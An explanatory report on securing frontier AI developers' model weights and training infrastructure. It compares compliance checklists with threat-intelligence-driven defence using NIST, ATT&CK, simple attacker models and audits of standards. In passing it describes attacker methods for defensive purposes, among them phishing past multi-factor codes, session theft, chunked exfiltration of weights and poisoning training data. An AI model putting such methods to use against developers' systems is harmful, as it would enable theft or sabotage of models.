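# Compliance-based and threat-intelligence-driven security for AI developers' model weights and training infrastructure

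## What must be protected, and the two approaches to protecting it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Training a new model takes months and a great deal of computing power, but an intruder could copy the resulting files in hours. Security standards for these companies draw on two traditions. In compliance-based security, an organisation chooses and judges its safeguards by whether they satisfy a published list of requirements. In threat-intelligence-driven (or threat-informed) security, it chooses, ranks and tests them by what its attackers do or will probably do. Many organisations mix the two. Which approach AI developers should prioritise is an open question, partly because their most valuable asset, the model, is so different from a bank's money or a hospital's records.

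### Model weights and training infrastructure

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them, using enormous amounts of data, until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs".

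Training infrastructure is everything a developer uses to train and run models internally: accelerators (the specialised chips that do the calculations), networks, code, data and staff access to all of these. It is much harder to isolate than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a developer can gather weights on a few secured servers, while the know-how behind training is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. An engineer can reveal a training method in conversation, which is not possible with a set of weights.

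Stealing weights is attractive because the thief avoids nearly all the cost of developing a model. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. After the theft, the thief needs only the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

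A developer cannot revoke a stolen model the way a company can reset a stolen password. Once the model runs on somebody else's machines, the developer's usage limits, monitoring and account bans do not apply to that copy, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests or pass the files on. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked"; the press reports it cited concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The commercial loss shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one. The danger falls less if the stolen model can, say, help someone build a weapon, because it keeps that ability even after better models appear.

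The large size of model weights helps defenders. RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes and to keep growing. Sending one terabyte out of a building at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours, so a security team can watch for the transfer and try to slow it down.

In sabotage, unlike theft, the attacker changes something instead of copying it. They might slip poisoned examples into the training data, alter the training code, edit the stored weights, or ruin a long training run. California's law covers both acts, since it requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer". A developer that detects sabotage can often go back to a clean earlier copy of its model, whereas detecting a completed theft does not undo it. The two also require different safeguards, because a cap on data leaving the weight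 store does not stop corrupted data from coming in. RAND's study covered only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, not data poisoning, so its findings apply only partly to training infrastructure.

### From a catalogue of controls to a certificate

Compliance-based security is built from controls, which are specific safeguards that a standard requires, such as two-person approval for access to weights. The compliance cycle begins with a catalogue of controls. The main American catalogue is SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It sorts controls into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk, and NIST added several controls in August 2025.

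No organisation implements the whole catalogue. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) offers three preset selections of controls, called baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organisation chooses one by estimating how much harm would follow if its information lost confidentiality (an unauthorised person reads it), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (nobody can use it). The most severe of the three harms determines the baseline. A store of frontier weights would need the high baseline on confidentiality alone.

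The organisation then tailors the baseline to its system. It may drop controls that do not fit, substitute others, set values such as the number of failed logins before an account locks, and add controls against specific threats. It must record its reasons. When many organisations run the same kind of system, an expert group can tailor the baseline once for all of them and publish the result as an overlay, a fully specified set of controls and guidance for that kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes several overlays for AI, including one for AI developers.

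Staff then put the controls in place and collect evidence of them, such as exported settings, access logs, signed approvals and training records. In an audit, someone independent of the people who produced that evidence examines it. Assessors have traditionally marked each control as passed or failed. NIST itself sees a weakness in this, because protection usually comes from a combination of controls, and one failure may matter a great deal or hardly at all. It suggests judging groups of controls by the capability they provide together, such as secure remote login.

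The cycle ends in a document, and people outside the field tend to read too much into it. What it attests depends on the scheme:

- **SOC 2**, common among American software and cloud companies, ends in an accountant's report; strictly speaking there is no certificate. An independent accounting firm gives its opinion on whether the company's controls meet criteria for security and, if the company so chooses, for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.
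- **ISO 27001**, an international standard, does end in a certificate. An outside certification body attests that the organisation runs a management system for information security, within a stated scope: it assesses its risks, picks controls, justifies leaving out any on the standard's reference list, checks itself and fixes what it finds.
- **NIST SP 800-53** has no certificate of its own. In a US agency, a senior official reads the assessment and authorises the system to operate, which NIST equates with a decision to accept the remaining risk.

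None of these is a claim that a particular attacker would fail. Scope matters as much. If a developer's certificate covers the service it sells to customers but not the research cluster where training happens, a reader learns nothing from it about the security of the cluster, which holds the newest weights. The schemes are also not interchangeable. NIST publishes a table relating its controls to ISO 27001 but warns users not to assume that matching entries are equivalent.

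### From intelligence about attackers to changed defences

Threat intelligence is analysed information about attackers' identity, aims, tools and methods, used to guide decisions. In *Threat Intelligence*, a guide produced with the support of British government security bodies, Chismon and Ruks link it to preventing attacks or discovering them sooner. They describe a cycle that starts with requirements, where decision-makers state what they need to know narrowly enough that someone can act on the answer. An AI developer might ask which groups have tried to steal from AI or chip companies in the past two years, and how they got in.

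The next step is to collect information from news, paid data feeds, online forums, published investigations and security staff at other companies, who are often the most useful source. Buying more data does not guarantee seeing more threats. Chismon and Ruks cite research on three popular feeds of suspicious internet addresses, containing more than 20,000 in all, that found an overlap of as little as 1%. They suspect this is partly because each feed captured only a small fraction of what attackers were using and partly because much of the content was worthless.

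Analysts then work out what the material means for their own organisation. Context Information Security's *Integrating Threat Intelligence* breaks a credible threat into intent, opportunity and capability, and distinguishes politically motivated hackers, organised criminals, state-sponsored groups and insiders. For example, an activist may intend to embarrass an AI company but lack the capability to reach its weights, while a foreign intelligence service may have the capability and need only an opportunity. A developer can use these judgements to write its threat model, a statement of which attackers, with which abilities, its systems are meant to withstand.

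Threat intelligence products vary with the reader. A board needs a few lines of prose on who is interested in the company. Network defenders need descriptions of attackers' methods, and their machines can take in lists of malicious addresses directly. Everyone would like warning of specific attacks, but it is rare. Chismon and Ruks note that a private company has no legal way to access the channels where states plan their attacks. An AI developer worried about states therefore depends on governments for these warnings, the most valuable kind of intelligence.

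To turn reports into defences, analysts translate them into a common vocabulary of attack techniques, the recurring methods that attackers use. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of these techniques, which is built from reported attacks. ATLAS is its counterpart for attacks on AI systems. *What is Threat-Informed Defense?*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, explains that an attacker can swap an internet address or modify a malicious file in minutes, but has to rethink the whole operation to change how it works. Defences against techniques therefore stay useful for longer.

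Attackers use techniques in sequence, and the defence company Lockheed Martin popularised the term "kill chain" for the stages of an intrusion. The attacker studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs a foothold, controls it remotely and finally carries out the intrusion's purpose. ATT&CK divides intrusions more finely by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining first access, stealing credentials, moving to other machines or carrying data out. Both schemes are useful because a defender who misses an intruder at one stage can still catch them at a later one.

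This helps against zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows of them or has fixed them. Neither approach can solve this problem directly, because a required update cannot be installed until it exists, and a catalogue of reported attacks will not contain a flaw nobody has reported. But an intruder who enters through a zero-day must still find the weights, gain read access to them and move them out, and may well use familiar techniques to do it.

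The last steps are changing the defences and testing them. *Threat-Informed Defense is a Mindset, Not a Technique* (Sundar, 2025) lists intelligence, defensive measures and testing as the three parts of the approach, where testing means imitating real adversaries. MITRE's centre also publishes tables that link security features and standards to the techniques they counter, so a team can look up which of its existing features counter a given technique. The team then uses the test results when setting the next round of requirements.

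The centre describes the evidence behind this as "what has happened rather than what could happen". Relying on such evidence is sound in an industry with thousands of recorded breaches, but very few thefts of model weights are publicly recorded. An AI developer therefore has to study attacks on other kinds of companies and guess how well the lessons apply.

### One stolen login in both cycles

Suppose an attacker obtains an engineer's login that can read an AI developer's stored model weights. RAND lists several ways this can happen: deceiving the engineer, cracking the password, finding exposed credentials, or expanding the access of a less privileged account. The attacker signs in at night from a rented server and starts copying the weights.

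A developer in the compliance cycle would have rated the weight store as high-impact and taken the high baseline. These are the controls in NIST's baselines that bear most directly on the case:

| Control | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login (a password plus another proof of identity) | yes | yes | yes |
| Least privilege (staff get only the access their work needs) | no | yes | yes |
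| Monitoring of accounts for atypical use | no | no | yes |
| Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) | no | no | yes |
| Dual authorization (two people must approve an action) | no | no | no |
| Red-team exercises (broader simulated attacks) | no | no | no |

The security team turns on multi-factor login, trims permissions and sets an alert for odd behaviour. The auditor checks the settings, a sample of access reviews and last year's penetration test, and passes every control. These controls stop a thief who has only a password. But passing the multi-factor control doesn't show which kind of multi-factor login the company uses. An attacker with a fake login page can collect a texted code along with the password, while a hardware key that checks the site's address prevents this. The attacker may also steal the session after the engineer has logged in, which bypasses the login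 checks entirely.

NIST says that its baselines do not address insiders or advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time), and that organisations facing either will probably need more controls from its catalogue. The catalogue includes two-person approval. A developer that tailors the baseline properly will add this control, but one that wants only a clean result against the baseline has no reason to.

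In the threat-informed cycle, analysts would first ask how intruders at comparable companies obtained staff logins and what they did next. If the collected reports described a group that steals live sessions and then behaves like an ordinary employee, analysts would map this to the ATT&CK technique Valid Accounts and to the techniques for collecting and removing data that followed. Chismon and Ruks give a real example of how such a finding changes defences. Attackers were extracting readable passwords from a computer's memory and replaying them through a standard administration tool, so defenders could stop administrators from logging in to machines interactively and make sure that logs captured any use of the tool. Context Information Security mentions another likely response, two-factor login on sensitive systems, which was also the starting point of the compliance cycle.

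After that, the two approaches differ. A developer guided by threat intelligence would protect the weight store with hardware keys, access from company-managed laptops only, a second person's approval for any bulk read, and a limit on how fast data can leave. To test these controls, the developer would give its red team a working engineer's login, tell the team to get the weights out, and record how far it gets and when anyone notices.

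The hard part is detecting a theft. Sundar observes that many techniques in ATT&CK are not malicious in themselves, because attackers often use tools already in place for legitimate work. Engineers at an AI developer move weights around every day, so an alert sensitive enough to catch a theft may go off so often that staff learn to ignore it.

The threat-informed team can also miss things that a checklist would have caught. If the stolen login belonged to an engineer who left in March, the team should have closed the account then. All three of NIST's baselines include account management, and the need for it is clear without knowing anything about attackers. A team focused on the methods of foreign intelligence services might never get round to closing old accounts.

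### Choosing, checking and enforcing

How a developer chooses its safeguards, how anyone checks that they work, and who can hold the developer to them are separate questions. Arguments about the two approaches often mix them up, so that "compliance" comes to mean a fixed list, a paper audit and a regulator, and "threat-informed" comes to mean expert judgement, simulated attacks and no outside authority. These features can also occur in other combinations. Experts can derive a fixed list from an analysis of attackers, as RAND did with its security levels for AI developers. NIST's high baseline is a compliance list that includes penetration testing. An auditor can check whether a company changed its defences after its last threat assessment.

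Enforcement is the easiest of the three to separate from the others. California law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights. The law also forbids the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with that framework, and violations carry civil penalties. The developer still chooses its own safeguards, because the law doesn't list specific controls. A SOC 2 report, by contrast, involves published criteria and an independent check, but usually only customers insist on either. A developer with an excellent intelligence team may choose better safeguards than any standard would, but outsiders have only the developer's word that it has done so.

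A third label in these debates, "risk-based security", overlaps both approaches. Risk here combines how likely an attack is with how much harm it would do. NIST calls its process risk-based, but an organisation chooses its baseline by rating the potential harm and uses information about its particular attackers mainly when tailoring that baseline. Threat-informed defence, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense defines it, starts with likelihood and uses it to rank threats. A developer that calls its security risk-based could therefore be working from a list of controls or from knowledge of its attackers.

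## The theoretical case for each approach

The theoretical argument against compliance starts from doubt that defenders can judge well how likely an attack is, which they must do to estimate risk. Baskerville (2005), in *Information Warfare*, contrasted how businesses and armed forces think about computer security. Businesses assume that risks are predictable, measurable and persistent. If last year's fraud losses are a good guide to next year's, a manager can weigh the price of a safeguard against the losses it would prevent, install it and keep improving it. People who prepare for information warfare (attacks on computer systems as part of a conflict) assume that risks are unpredictable, impossible to measure and short-lived. They need to adapt quickly, and they learn more by exploring new methods than by perfecting old ones. Baskerville expected the military assumptions to fit a growing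 number of companies.

Business thinking draws on probability theory, which deals with how often an attack will succeed, while military thinking draws on possibility theory, which deals with whether it could succeed at all, given what the attacker can do. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, but the possibility of a group of events equals that of its most possible member. Suppose there are four ways to steal a model's weights, all fully possible. Closing three removes their share of the probability, but theft remains just as possible because the fourth is still open. *Possibility Theory in Protecting National Information Infrastructure* (Baskerville and Portougal, 2005) recommends the possibilistic view for high-stakes systems that skilled professionals may attack persistently, a description that fits a store of frontier weights.

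The military view also treats speed as a measure of security. Baskerville (2004), in *Agile Security for Information Warfare*, described a gap opening between fixed safeguards and constantly changing company systems, while attackers also keep changing their methods. Military units judge themselves by how fast they can observe a change, interpret it, decide what to do and act. The side that completes this cycle markedly faster has the advantage. A company that revises its controls only for a yearly audit completes the cycle once a year, while an attacker may prepare a new tool in days. Baskerville argued this analytically, without empirical tests, and conceded that most sensational reports of the time about vulnerable infrastructure were overblown.

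This reasoning counts against fixed lists but only partly supports threat intelligence. A team that ranks techniques by how often attackers have used them is also thinking probabilistically, and its ranking, like the auditor's list, omits attacks that nobody has reported. Unpredictable risk more directly supports being able to detect and contain attacks the company did not foresee. Baskerville, Spagnoletti and Kim (2014), in *Incident-Centered Information Security*, later compared three European organisations and found that they balanced preventing the threats they could predict with responding to those they could not.

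### Knowing the opponent

*A Review and Theoretical Explanation of the ‘Cyberthreat-Intelligence (CTI) Capability’* (Shin and Lowry, 2020) makes a more modest case for intelligence. Shin and Lowry give the example of boxers, who can work on their general defence or train for the next opponent's style, and who improve their odds by doing both. They likewise see threat intelligence as a complement to the "general readiness" that companies seek through conventional risk management.

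Comparing threat intelligence to a boxer's study of an opponent slightly overstates the value of intelligence, because boxers know whom they will fight and when. An AI developer may face a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group and a disgruntled employee in the same year, and time spent preparing for one is not available for the others. General readiness is worth more when a defender is less sure who will attack. Threat intelligence also depends heavily on staff, who, according to Shin and Lowry, need analytical skill, the ability to fit a response to its context, and practical experience. A developer without such staff gains little from buying intelligence reports.

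In *Towards an Intelligence-Driven Information Security Risk Management Process for Organisations* (2013), Webb, Maynard and colleagues at the University of Melbourne wrote that many organisations treat compliance as the goal instead of a means to protection. Laws and standards have to suit many organisations, so their provisions are vague, and a company can satisfy all of them without being secure. Organisations also guess at risks without investigating them, and often assess them only quarterly or yearly, so they miss what happens in between.

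Webb and colleagues trace these faults to poor situation awareness, a concept from Mica Endsley's theory of how people make decisions in changing conditions. People with good situation awareness perceive what is happening, understand what it means for their goals, and can predict what will happen next. A security manager at an AI developer might see that an engineer's account is reading weight files at night, realise that the engineer is on holiday, and foresee that the files will leave the network within hours. An auditor who confirms that logging is on has shown only that someone could have noticed the activity.

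In *Foundations for an Intelligence-driven Information Security Risk-management System*, Webb, Ahmad and colleagues (2016) propose a system that imitates the way US intelligence agencies inform decision-makers. They pieced together how the agencies do this from 71 documents. In their system, a company attaches a security specialist to each important business process, and the specialists run a continuous, twelve-phase version of the intelligence cycle for the security manager.

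This work is weak evidence against compliance. Webb and colleagues found no studies that made general claims about how effective risk assessments are, and based their complaints on case studies and other scholars' criticism. In *Information Security Risk Management* (2014), Webb, Maynard and colleagues also softened the main complaint, from saying that organisations aim for compliance over protection to saying that they assess risks perfunctorily. By 2016 they were attributing all three faults to habits of behaviour and none to the design of the standard process. ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard that they take as best practice, already tells organisations to identify threats and watch for changes. People who carried out that process badly could also carry out a twelve-phase intelligence cycle badly.

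Nobody had tried the new design in a real organisation when the 2016 paper appeared. A focus group of six security specialists thought it workable, though one doubted that most organisations would find it worth the cost. The same group's earlier paper, *A situation awareness model for information security risk management* (Webb, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014), presented its model as a complement to the existing process.

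### What an auditor can check

The same focus group raised the problem that staff who rate risks have reasons to distort their ratings, which supports the case for compliance. One participant told Webb and colleagues that people who want funding will raise a risk, and "if they want their bonus, they'll lower the risk". An AI developer in a hurry to release a model has a similar reason to conclude that no serious attacker is interested in it. An outsider who disagrees would have to redo the analysis, probably without seeing the intelligence behind it. An auditor can much more easily check whether a system requires two people to approve a bulk copy of the weights, by asking an engineer to try making a copy alone.

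Because outsiders can verify compliance with a list of requirements, they can also use the list to compare companies and enforce rules. If two developers must meet the same requirements and their audits cover equivalent systems, a customer can see where each falls short. A regulator can penalise a company for lacking a required control. Poor judgement about attackers is harder to penalise, because the company can say it relied on the best information it had, and nobody may learn for years whether it was wrong.

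Lists are also a good way to prevent routine failures. *Sharing Is Caring*, a paper on threat intelligence, describes rule-based security as protection against "known knowns", such as weak passwords, and the risk-based approach of ISO 27001 as help against "known unknowns". Accounts left open after staff leave are also a known known, and a developer loses nothing by making it a rule to close them and checking every month that this has been done.

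A developer can follow a list of security controls without having secret or uncertain information. This matters most when the attackers are states, whose plans a private company cannot lawfully see. A government agency that learns of a new attack method can add a control to a public standard without revealing how it found out. One member of the Melbourne focus group, the chief information officer of an Australian government body, pointed out that the country's signals intelligence agency already publishes a manual of technical controls. He or she wanted the agency to share other kinds of intelligence too. However, readers who never learn the reason for a control cannot tell when it has stopped being useful.

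### How good intelligence has to be

A simple hypothetical model can show what threat intelligence must achieve to improve on a compliance checklist. An attacker will try exactly one of four paths to a developer's weights: a stolen login (probability 0.4), a flaw in internet-facing software (0.3), a compromised supplier (0.2) or a bribed employee (0.1). The attempt fails if the developer has closed that path; otherwise it succeeds and the developer loses 100 units. All four paths cost the same to close, and the budget covers two.

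A developer who closes two paths at random has an even chance of closing the one the attacker tries, so the expected loss is 50. With correct intelligence, the developer closes the login and software paths. The remaining paths have a combined probability of 0.3, so the expected loss falls to 30. If the intelligence ranks the paths backwards, the developer closes the supplier and employee paths, and the expected loss is 70.

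Let *q* be the probability that the intelligence is right, and suppose that it is exactly backwards whenever it is wrong. The expected loss is then

30*q* + 70(1 − *q*) = 70 − 40*q*,

which is below 50 only if *q* is above 0.5. Intelligence has to be right more than half the time to do better than chance.

That threshold depends on how the intelligence fails. If a developer with wrong intelligence does no worse than chance, the expected loss is 50 − 20*q*, and even a small probability of being right helps. The danger is a backward ranking, which can arise when an attacker plants false clues or when the developer borrows a ranking from an industry with different attackers, such as banking, where attackers mostly want money.

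The model is also unfair to compliance, since the people who write standards have usually studied many breaches and do not pick controls at random. There are six ways to close two of the four paths:

| Paths closed | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Login and software | 30 |
| Login and supplier | 40 |
| Login and employee | 50 |
| Software and supplier | 50 |
| Software and employee | 60 |
| Supplier and employee | 70 |

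Intelligence must be right more than 75% of the time to beat an imperfect list that closes the login and supplier paths. It also costs money. If analysts and data cost 8 units, intelligence must be right more than 70% of the time just to beat a random choice.

Under the same numbers, a regulator would struggle to judge a developer's intelligence by results. Suppose the regulator thinks the intelligence is equally likely to be right or backwards, and then an attack fails. Attacks fail 70% of the time against a developer with correct intelligence and 30% of the time against one with backwards intelligence, so the regulator's confidence that the intelligence is right should rise from 50% to 70%. That is a modest gain, and a failed attack may happen only once in several years and may go unnoticed. By contrast, an auditor might find out within days which two paths the developer has closed.

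### When the attacker can see the defences

If the attacker sees which paths are closed and switches to an open one, such as going through a supplier when the login path is closed, the loss is 100 whether the developer chose its two paths from a list or from intelligence. It would still be 100 if the developer had closed three. The original probabilities described what the attacker would do before seeing the defences, so they no longer hold once the developer acts on them.

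Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. The attacker carries out the third, so the attacks that experts considered most likely never happen. According to Rios and Rios Insua's summary of the dispute, Ezell and colleagues defend conventional methods for estimating terrorism risk, arguing that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether the danger is a terrorist or a natural hazard. Brown and Cox reply that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can choose their targets by studying the defender's priorities.

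Secrecy is only a partial answer, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine two possible attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the death toll of one attack to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce the toll of each to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the attack with better odds would spend the whole budget on defending against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Defending against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. Someone targeting an AI developer could do comparable research by testing tools against the same security products the developer uses, or by looking around quietly after a first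 break-in.

Splitting the budget works in that example because defences can be partial, which the four-path model ruled out. If the developer in that model could make every path stop half of all attempts, the expected loss would be 50 whichever path the attacker chose. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives the general pattern that a defender should concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most effect when threats arise by chance, but spread them to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the opponent is strategic. A spread defence is weaker against persistent attackers, however. An attacker who can try all four paths in turn, with independent odds and no penalty for failing, gets in about 94% of the time.

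A barrier that all paths must cross is more robust. If it stops 80% of attempts to remove the weights, the expected loss is 20, however the attacker got in. For AI developers, the obvious candidate is a limit on outbound bandwidth, although someone could still carry a disk out of the building. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses the counterterrorist equivalent, border defence, which protects every site at once if it succeeds. Powell puts intelligence and counterterrorist operations in the same group. A state that arrests the attackers does not have to guess their target. An AI developer cannot arrest foreign spies, so it mostly uses intelligence to choose which paths to close, which is less useful against an attacker who can switch paths.

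The case for a common barrier does not depend on either approach. Engineers can find such a barrier by tracing how data leaves their own systems, which requires little knowledge of any particular attacker. They can then write it into a standard for auditors to check.

An attacker who sees everything and switches paths without extra effort or expense is an extreme assumption. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) comes close to it, with models in which an intelligent attacker moves after the defender and both sides have the same information. Real attackers have incomplete information, limited budgets and habits, and some of the dangers a developer faces involve no planning. If half of all attackers switch paths and half do not, correct intelligence leaves an expected loss of 65, against 75 for a random choice, a benefit of 10 units instead of 20. The opposite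 mistake is to plan as if attackers will not react. A uniform security baseline has this weakness, as does the "all-hazards" planning that Zhuang and Bier (2007) criticize, in which governments look for protections that work against every type of emergency without explicitly considering how terrorists will respond.

Publishing a standard can show attackers which defences to expect. If a developer closes two paths at random and hides its choice, an attacker who gets one attempt is back to even odds. A detailed public list removes that uncertainty if developers follow it to the letter and do nothing more. But Brown and Cox point out that credible information about strong defences can also deter attackers. In one version of their example, an attacker who can research both A and B finds neither worth trying 28% of the time. Such deterrence works best on attackers with something to lose, and a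 state that can deny its involvement may lose little by failing.

The four-path model ends when the attacker gets in, so it leaves out the chance that defenders who know how intruders behave will catch one on the way to the weights. It also represents intelligence as a single forecast, although analysts can revise their rankings as attackers change course. Both simplifications make intelligence look less useful than it may be. The model also omits the work of keeping paths closed, where a list with regular checks has the advantage.

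### When the score becomes the goal

A developer that closes any two of the four paths can report 50% coverage, but its expected loss may range from 30 to 70, depending on which two it closes. If the supplier and employee paths were slightly cheaper to close, a team whose bonus depended on coverage would close those two and leave open the paths the attacker prefers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

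A weakness of compliance is that auditors see evidence of protection but rarely the protection itself. If a rule requires managers to review staff access every quarter, a manager who approves 300 names in five minutes produces the same record as one who spends two days checking whether each engineer still needs to read the weights. The careful manager gets no credit for the extra time and has less left for other requirements. If customers and regulators see only the audit result, the company has little reason to pay for careful reviews and may adopt the rule only symbolically, as researchers have described in hospitals.

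A threat-informed programme can go wrong in the same way. Security teams often mark the techniques in ATT&CK that they can detect and report the total. One detection rule may be enough to count a technique as covered, even though attackers can carry out most techniques in several ways and the rule catches only one. An analyst might spend a week writing ten easy rules, or spend it learning to distinguish an attacker using a stolen session from an engineer doing normal work. The easy rules would add ten to the total and the harder work at most one, even though the harder work may matter far more for protecting the weights. Vendors encourage this habit. *HTB for Blue Teams*, a Hack The Box advertisement for security training, promises "90% MITRE and NIST coverage in 6 months", treating both attack techniques and compliance controls as checklists.

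Maturity scores for intelligence teams create a similar temptation. *Maturing the cyber threat intelligence program*, from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, advises companies to meet the needs of the people who use the intelligence rather than aim for a high score on an industry framework. Money may be better spent on good-enough reports for a team that can act on them than on excellent reports for a team that can't.

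Simulated attacks are harder to pass with paperwork, because the result depends on whether the testers reach the weights. But a developer that chooses the testers, start date and permitted methods can still prepare for the test. If the exercise always begins with a stolen login, the security team will get better at detecting stolen logins, but not necessarily other attacks.

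## What close reading of security standards has found

A company can meet every requirement honestly and still be insecure if the requirements are flawed. Researchers look for flaws by reading standards line by line or by matching their controls against catalogues of known attacks. These methods can reveal gaps, vague wording and outdated rules, but researchers need records of real breaches to find out whether attackers exploit these flaws.

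### Problems that remain after perfect compliance

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) audited three American standards: IRS Publication 1075, for agencies that hold federal tax information; PCI DSS 3.2, for businesses that handle payment cards; and CIP 007-6, one of a series for the North American electricity grid. They assumed that an organisation does exactly what the text requires and nothing more. At least three researchers read each standard, noted anything that would leave such an organisation insecure, and rated each problem's likelihood and severity.

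All four compliance experts whom Stevens and colleagues consulted had seen auditors use such documents as checklists, which supports the assumption even though NIST insists that nobody should use them this way. Companies can also have a legal reason to follow a standard to the letter. As Choi (2025) notes in *NIST's Software UnStandards*, Ohio shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement suitable controls, such as those in a NIST framework.

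The researchers found 148 problems:

| Standard | Controls | Problems | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

These counts are a poor way to rank the standards. CIP 007-6 has the most problems per control, yet Stevens and colleagues judged its controls the strongest of the three.

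About half of the problems (76) were processes described in too little detail for anyone to carry them out securely. For example, PCI DSS required assessors to check only a sample of systems for improperly stored card data, although automated tools could easily search all of them. Another 24 problems came from ambiguous wording. PCI DSS did not specify how soon a company must fix weaknesses found by a penetration test, or who must fix them. An assessor told the researchers that companies often put off the repairs, then assign one or two people to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Three controls were impossible to enforce.

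The remaining 45 would expose data even if staff followed the instructions. The tax standard let technicians restore a backup without checking whether an intruder had tampered with it. An AI developer that responds to sabotage by restoring an earlier copy of its model needs that check. PCI DSS applied only to the part of the network that holds card data, so a company could pass with no security on neighbouring machines, which an intruder might use to reach that data. A standard that covered only an AI developer's weight store would have the same flaw.

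Some rules made security worse. The tax standard still required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down. Under PCI DSS, assessors had to examine automated monitoring only where a company had it, so a company could avoid the extra check by not installing any.

### What practitioners and standards bodies made of the findings

The four experts checked 49 of the problems, a sample weighted towards the most serious. They rejected three, called 10 plausible and confirmed 36, meaning that they had seen the problem or its effects themselves. Nearly all the confirmed problems were in the tax and card standards. The grid expert, who had helped write the CIP standards, confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible, explaining that other documents in the series also help protect the same systems.

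Two New York City officials rejected two findings about the tax standard because the city does more than the standard requires. One was that the standard left the names of a taxpayer's relatives unprotected, but the city encrypts whole tax records. Organisations that follow a standard therefore do not always share its gaps. The city officials and the grid expert also thought the problems were less likely to cause harm than the researchers did. Four experts are too few to say how common these weaknesses are, and none of them measured whether attackers had exploited any.

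Getting the standards changed was difficult. Stevens and colleagues contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies. The card industry's council was more receptive. The next version of its standard extended the rules to the whole network, and its working group considered the comments on ambiguous wording. The grid expert promised to raise the findings in future working groups, but the next revision was years away. The researchers also asked to list their findings in the public register of known software flaws, but the US government's computer emergency team and MITRE replied that it did not cover standards.

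About half of the problems in the tax standard were in a single section, which the IRS had copied from older versions of NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST had since updated the catalogue twice. A standard for AI developers that copies NIST's controls could become outdated in the same way, unless it refers to the current catalogue or someone is responsible for updating the copy.

### Whether a process exists and whether it works

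Clearer wording would not solve every problem. In a short opinion piece, *Information Security Standards Focus on the Existence of Process, Not Its Content* (2006), Mikko Siponen argued that an organisation can have all the prescribed security processes without achieving what they are for. An AI developer might have a written plan for responding to intrusions, a named person in charge and a yearly exercise, and so satisfy an auditor who checks that these exist, but still take three weeks to notice that someone has copied its newest model.

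Siponen and Willison, in *Information security management standards* (2009), analysed four international guidelines, including BS 7799, a forerunner of ISO 27001. They found that all four were too general and took too little account of differences between organisations and their security needs. Accommodating those differences is harder if standards also specify who must do what, and by when, as Stevens and colleagues advised, because more exactly worded controls fit fewer organisations. This would be less of a problem for a standard written only for frontier AI developers, because it would apply to a handful of companies with similar assets.

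Such a standard could also require results, such as the security team noticing within an hour when someone copies the weights in an unannounced test. An auditor could check this as easily as whether a plan exists, and would learn much more from it.

### Matching controls to attack techniques

A second way to study a standard is to ask which attacks its controls address. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tables that link controls to attack techniques, which it calls a bridge between threat-informed and traditional control-based approaches. The table for SP 800-53 and ATT&CK 14.1 contains 5,047 links from 107 controls. Three control families (access control, configuration management, and system and information integrity) account for 70% of them.

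The technique "Data Transfer Size Limits" in the table matters especially for model weights. An intruder sends data out in small pieces to avoid setting off an alarm for large transfers. A thief could move a terabyte of weights in 10,000 pieces of 100 megabytes each. The centre links seven controls to this technique. The uses in the right-hand column are illustrations of how an AI developer might apply them.

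| Control | Possible use against a slow theft of weights |
|---|---|
| Information flow enforcement | Block the weight store from sending data to unapproved destinations |
| Continuous monitoring | Check regularly that the other safeguards still work |
| Baseline configuration | Keep an approved setup for every server that holds weights |
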